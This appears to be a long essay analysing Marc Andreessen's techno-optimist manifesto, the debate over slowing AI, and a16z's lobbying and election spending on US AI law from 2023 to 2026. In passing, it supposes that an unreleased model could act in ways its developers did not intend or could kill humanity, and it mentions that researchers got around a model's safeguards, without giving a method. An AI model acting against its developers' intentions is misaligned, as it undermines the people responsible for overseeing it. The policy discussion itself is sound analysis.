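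His main example is nuclear power. As he tells it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new plant for 40 years after Nixon called for 1,000. Meanwhile, millions of people a year have died from smoke from wood and other fuels burnt in their homes. He blames the precautionary principle, which he describes as a ban on any technology that nobody has proved harmless. He calls it a "universal solvent" for stopping new technology because anyone can imagine a harm.

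The example is good, but he exaggerates it. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing dirtier fuels, so building more plants would probably have saved many more lives. It is true that the commission authorised no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. But American utilities had already cancelled dozens of orders by 1978, because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive. Families in poor countries burn wood mainly because they cannot afford anything better, and an American regulator has little influence over that.

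Andreessen also writes that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle to West German policy on air pollution in the early 1970s. The version governments adopted at Rio in 1992 is milder than the one he describes. Under it, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can follow this rule and still approve a reactor or an AI model. Meyer similarly objects that risk management and tech ethics, which the manifesto lists as enemies, can guide progress without blocking it.

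Even if all of Andreessen's figures are right, "murder" is the wrong word, because murderers intend to kill and people who want to slow AI generally intend to save lives. If failing to bring about a life-saving technology were murder, an investor who put a billion dollars into cryptocurrency instead of drug research would be guilty too. Bastiat's principle also applies to both sides, since nobody can see the people saved when a safety rule prevents a disaster.

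The better question is how large the two unseen costs are. Suppose that a year's delay in AI costs 5 million lives, about one in twelve of the deaths that now occur each year. Suppose also that there is some chance of AI killing all 8.2 billion people alive. The delay saves as many lives as it costs if it reduces that chance by

5 million / 8.2 billion = 0.0006, or about 0.06 percentage points

These numbers are illustrative, and reasonable people would change them. If AI could prevent 50 million deaths a year, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.6 percentage points. The threshold is lower for anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent. Counting years of life rather than lives lowers it too, because medicine mostly saves old people, while extinction would also kill children.

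On these numbers, someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent should accept a year's delay if it removes at least about 1/160 of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent should refuse the delay even if it removed the risk entirely. Andreessen is closer to the second position. In his June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that AI is not alive.

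The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputed the essay in "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI", and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. Patel published his response in June 2023, four months before the manifesto, though some accounts treat it as a reply to the manifesto. The claim about category errors is weak, since a chess program is not alive either, yet it takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win.

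For anyone who thinks the risk is more than tiny, the main question is whether delay reduces it. Supporters of delay say that researchers need time to learn how to test and control these systems, and that governments need time to write rules and prepare for accidents. Opponents reply that researchers learn most about safety by studying the most capable models, so they might learn little during a pause. A pause in one country could also let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. And if companies kept buying chips during the pause, AI might improve more suddenly once it ended. A delay that raised the risk by 0.06 percentage points would add another 5 million expected deaths to the first 5 million.

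Both sides can be right about different kinds of delay. A company that spends three months testing a model before release will probably learn something about it, while a year-long halt by one country might only change who develops the technology first. Some defenders of acceleration also argue that nobody can predict the long-run effects of either choice, so policy should be based on lives saved or lost in the near term, which are easier to count. But extinction within a few decades would also be a near-term loss of life, and it remains possible even if nobody knows how likely it is.

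### Optimists who would steer

Some objections came from people who like most of the manifesto. The statistician Nate Silver, in his book *On the Edge* (2024), counted about 108 statements in it and agreed with 84 per cent of them. He disagreed with Andreessen about accelerating AI because of the existential risk. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Fortune (2023), also called himself a techno-optimist but said that techno-optimists need not ignore the risks. Smith, in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, welcomed the manifesto as an "uncompromising blast" against the gloom of the 2010s but noted a couple of disagreements.

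Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the Ethereum blockchain, gave the fullest alternative in his November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, notes that the essay won praise both from people who wanted to speed AI up and from people who disagreed with them. Buterin agrees that delay does great harm. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, where the overall rise is much larger than even the drops during the world wars, and he thinks American drug regulators are far too cautious.

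Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what drives progress. Technology often fixes the problems that earlier technology caused, but Buterin argues that people have to make this happen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for research. Neither resulted from an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'". He also considers AI a new kind of mind that might overtake ours, so he thinks the history of telephones and aeroplanes is a poor guide to it.

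Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. These include cleaner indoor air, early detection and needle-free vaccines for pandemics, and more secure phones and browsers against hackers. To counter false claims, he likes Community Notes, a feature on X that shows users a correction when people with differing politics rate it as helpful. He expects such tools to reduce the need for coercion, such as orders to stay at home during a pandemic.

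He is almost as wary of safety plans that give a few people great power. When he asked his followers whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years, they overwhelmingly chose delay, whichever monopolist he proposed. d/acc answers the e/acc founders' fear of world government better than the manifesto does, because it addresses the danger without putting anyone in charge of the technology.

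The plan's weakness is that a defence against very capable AI would have to be ready before the damage occurred, whereas people had years to notice and respond to the damage to the ozone layer and London's smog. It is also often hard to know in advance whether a discovery will help attackers or defenders more, since some tools, such as programs that find security flaws, are useful to both.

### A creed and its critics

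Other critics focused more on the manifesto's form than on its economics. The political scientist Henry Farrell, writing in The Economist in December 2023, counted 113 uses of "We believe" and called the text a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress". The historian Adam Tooze described it as a faith-based view of history. The economist Joshua Gans, more gently, said that he liked technology too but had never felt the urge to write it a love letter.

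The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism* defends the manifesto's form by arguing that manifestos exist to rally believers and provoke opponents, not to persuade. That is a fair description of the genre, but it fits less well with Andreessen's professed values, which include "testing ideas empirically" and a preference for "questions that can't be answered" over "answers that can't be questioned". The manifesto supports its 50:1 ratio only by naming Nordhaus and adding "QED".

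Ezra Klein, in a New York Times column, called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism". He argued that the manifesto is only partly about technology, and that Andreessen's real complaint is that people were once brave and strong but have become soft. On this reading, Andreessen wants technology to bring the old virtues back. This fits the passages on conquest and the Last Man well, but it does not answer the economic argument. Pethokoukis complained that Klein had dismissed fifty years of bad policy as an overcorrection.

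Andreessen was more generous, and said he hands out another of Klein's columns whenever he can. In "The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism" (2023), Klein argued that the government was making it harder to build American chip factories by attaching unrelated conditions to its subsidies. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that it read like something he would have written himself, given the time and talent.

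## From the manifesto to lobbying and elections, 2023 to 2026

The manifesto describes techno-optimism as a material philosophy, "not a political philosophy". It names no AI bill, though its list of enemies includes "existential risk" and "trust and safety". Andreessen had made his case about AI law four months earlier, in the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Shin (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen told the technology analyst Ben Thompson he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

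### Baptists and bootleggers

In that essay, Andreessen (2023) explains the demand for AI regulation with a model that the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers gained from the bans because they could sell liquor without legal competition. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who honestly fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of large AI companies, who want the government to protect a few approved firms from start-ups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

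A rule can have this effect even if it applies to everybody. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would spend half its revenue on them. Andreessen's example is the Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to control the big banks. He points out that those banks are now much larger.

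Andreessen had some reason for suspicion in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Andreessen said that companies usually fight their regulators, but this time "the wolf is being invited into the henhouse" (Fortune, 2023).

If the model is right, large AI companies should keep asking for strict rules. Three later disputes show how some of them behaved.

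| Dispute | Favoured the stricter outcome | Favoured the looser outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously and after amendments; Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, a16z |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, a16z |
| First draft of a federal testing order (May 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI | Meta, Elon Musk |

Most of the supposed bootleggers were on Andreessen's side in the first two disputes. Meta, on whose board Andreessen has sat for years, favoured looser regulation every time. OpenAI opposed the California bill only a year after Altman had asked for licences. Anthropic fits the bootlegger label better, but in 2024 it was a young company challenging much larger ones.

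SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether models that cost more than $100 million to train could cause disasters, and let the state sue developers who neglected this. Few start-ups could spend that much, so the bill would have exempted most of them. a16z's better argument was about open models. If Meta were held responsible for what others did with its free model, it might stop releasing it, which would hurt even exempt start-ups that built on it.

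Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Brice (2024) calls the opposition of Martin Casado, an a16z partner, a "winning crusade", but Newsom gave a different reason from Casado's. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### Little Tech and Donald Trump

In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) turned the argument about bootleggers into a programme for the firm. "Little Tech" is Andreessen and Horowitz's name for start-ups. They argue that successful companies use regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" and call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

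Later that month the two men endorsed Trump on their podcast. The Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers to tell the government the results of safety tests on their largest models. Andreessen said the two had "confirmed" the promise with Trump over dinner. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a June 2026 article by Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, quotes the podcast at length.

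Horowitz gave the main argument there: "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. Cars suit his argument because each crash harms few people and lawmakers could add speed limits and seat belt rules as they learned. His rule would work badly for a technology whose first serious accident was enormous. It also commits him to accepting regulation once the danger is real.

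Masnick writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. The podcast excerpts show only that the three men discussed the promise, and Trump had already pledged at an Iowa rally in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order. He revoked it on his first day back in office.

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* links the manifesto to Silicon Valley's support for Trump. The connection holds for people and arguments. Andreessen wrote the manifesto and endorsed Trump, and a former a16z partner, Sriram Krishnan, became a White House adviser on AI. Senior officials also repeated the bootlegger argument. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for rules might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency,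 accused people who warn of AI disaster of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

But Yandle's model was forty years old, and Vance and Sacks had both worked as venture capitalists, so they could have reached this view without Andreessen. None of this shows that the manifesto caused any law or executive order. Its economic and political arguments were already circulating before Andreessen wrote it.

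### The campaign against state laws

After Trump returned to office, the main threat to a16z's programme came from the states. The firm wanted federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

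In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation and said there must be "a central source of approval", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. A president cannot repeal a state law. The order instead directs the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, according to The Contrarian's *The Great AI Sellout*. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, says a16z successfully pushed for the order. Sacks and several large technology companies also wanted state AI laws preempted, so it is hard to say how much difference the firm made.

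a16z has proposals for filling the gap that preemption alone would leave. The June 2023 essay recommends that companies of every size build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competitors, and that open-source AI spread freely. It also recommends that governments enforce existing laws against people who commit crimes with AI and work with companies to use AI for defence, for example against hackers. a16z's December 2025 roadmap for federal legislation also favours regulating harmful uses instead of development. It adds protections for children and a national disclosure standard for developers, and it would let states police harmful uses within their borders.

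Punishing harmful use works well for fraud. The police can find a fraudster, a court can punish him, and the company that made his software need not be liable, just as a telephone company would not be. The approach is weaker when the user has nothing to lose or the harm is too large to compensate. It also does little about a model that a company has trained but not released. Thieves could steal the model, or it could act in ways its developers did not intend, and there may be no harmful use to punish until the damage has occurred.

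a16z presents the alternative as hostility to inventors. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* complains that policymakers treat builders as "a risk to contain rather than a force to empower". It blames the backlash against social media for a habit of treating every new technology company like Big Tech. This is a fair objection to rules that ignore a company's size, but the California bill had a high cost threshold.

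### Leading the Future

In August 2025 a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a network of political groups with a planned budget of $100 million. Its central group is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back AI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

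Estimates of the network's size vary because some of its groups do not have to name their donors. The committee said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). The tracker run by Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology writer Molly White, counts $80.8 million raised by the super PACs. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife Anna. Together these contributions come to $75 million, more than nine-tenths of White's total. The network argues that regulation entrenches big companies, but a third of this $75 million came from the president of one of the biggest AI companies and his wife.

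The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI. Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, and some of its advertisements attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir.

Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, found that two rival networks spent a combined $21.3 million for and against him. One was Public First, which supports AI safety regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His defeat did not affect the RAISE Act, which the governor had signed in December 2025.

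Sledge also found that Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still had $34 million. In the same analysis, Sledge reported that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White reported that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But she attributed $170 million of the spending to cryptocurrency groups in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), so her totals are weak evidence about AI groups alone.

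The losses also don't prove that voters were punishing the AI industry, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and many of the Republicans would probably have lost anyway. Gage cites more direct evidence, an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The industry also lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, though some of those voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous AI. Gage estimates that groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million, more than either her figure or White's for the industry side, so the losses don't show that the industry failed despite having more money.

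### The government restricts a model

By then the president whom Andreessen had endorsed was restricting AI himself. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited who could use it. Officials drafted an executive order under which the government would test such models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured voluntary testing, but Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg persuaded Trump not to sign it, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

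Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It set up a voluntary framework for releasing the most advanced models securely. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) highlights a clause under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

Ten days later the government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. Masnick (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor flaws that were already known. OpenAI then limited the release of its next model at the government's request. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in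 the same White House, called the result a de facto licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. By November Anthropic had announced a newer version, Fable 5.2, for general use.

Masnick accused Andreessen and Horowitz of hypocrisy, writing that they had warned Biden would shut down powerful models but said nothing while Trump did it. He concluded that they had always cared more about access to the president than about policy. Other opponents of regulation did object. Adam Thierer, of the libertarian R Street Institute, said in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic".

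Andreessen's public response was indirect. Coinlive summarises a satirical post from that month in which he gave mock arguments for and against AI regulation without choosing a side, including one in which regulators of an earlier age ban horse-drawn carriages. On 29 June a16z published *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), his conversation with a Washington think tank, in which he argued that regulation and other institutional obstacles were among the biggest barriers to progress. He still objected to regulation in general, but this was much milder than what he had said about Biden. He also had a reason to be tactful, since he advises Trump as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

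A more charitable explanation starts from Horowitz's statement in 2024 that governments should regulate when something happened that required it. A model that could help criminals break into computer systems may qualify. That reasoning would justify some regulation, though hardly rules that nobody could read in advance, and neither man appears to have offered it.

The vocabulary has changed as well. a16z's summaries of Andreessen's 2026 interviews are about productivity, expertise and human capability. *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) presents AI as "cognitive augmentation", and the firm's policy writing focuses on builders and start-ups. These texts do not rely on the techno-capital machine or the word "accelerationism", neither of which the policy argument ever needed. Andreessen has not disowned either, and a16z reposted his interview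 on accelerationism as recently as August 2025.

### Whose interests the argument serves

Johnston accuses a16z of wanting to write the rules for companies it owns shares in. His article surveys 18 of the firm's investments, including a business that runs fake social media accounts for advertisers and an AI tool promoted for cheating in job interviews. Masnick adds that a firm with a stake in OpenAI and a founder on Meta's board is an odd champion of Little Tech. John O'Farrell, a former general partner and the first to join the founders at a16z, also objected to the political spending. He wrote in *We Can’t Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (2026) that the industry's campaign "misreads the public mood entirely".

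Andreessen and Horowitz are open about their business interest. The Little Tech Agenda says that the firm's political work is entirely devoted to defending start-ups, which are its business. They argue that start-ups also make the country richer and safer. The manifesto's 50:1 ratio of public to private gain would strengthen this argument, but the ratio leaves out harm to third parties, which Johnston accuses these companies of causing.

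A financial motive does not make an argument wrong, whether the argument comes from Andreessen or from the AI executives he calls bootleggers. OpenAI would profit from the licences Altman requested and a16z would profit from Andreessen's opposition to them, so dismissing either argument because of its motive would justify dismissing the other. Comparing what each rule would cost large and small companies is a better way to judge the arguments.

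### Rules for 2027

By that measure, the new state laws do not look like the work of bootleggers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. a16z's better objection is that fifty states could write fifty different laws, which would burden a company as it grew.

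The newest proposals fit Andreessen's model more closely. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let a government agency block the training of a dangerous model. Parekh (2026) describes this as close to a licence to train, which is what Andreessen warned about in 2023. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model until at least January. The delay sets Anthropic back now, though a licence could protect it later if newcomers found the tests harder to pass.

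Altman and Brockman published their own call for limits on the same day. Brockman had helped fund Leading the Future, but the two positions are compatible because the OpenAI proposal gives government no role.

Parekh expects Senate Democrats to introduce a broad AI bill when their party takes control of Congress in January. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, while a16z wants it to replace state rules on how companies develop AI. Any bill will need Trump's signature. If Congress and the president cannot agree, the state laws will remain in force unless a court strikes them down.
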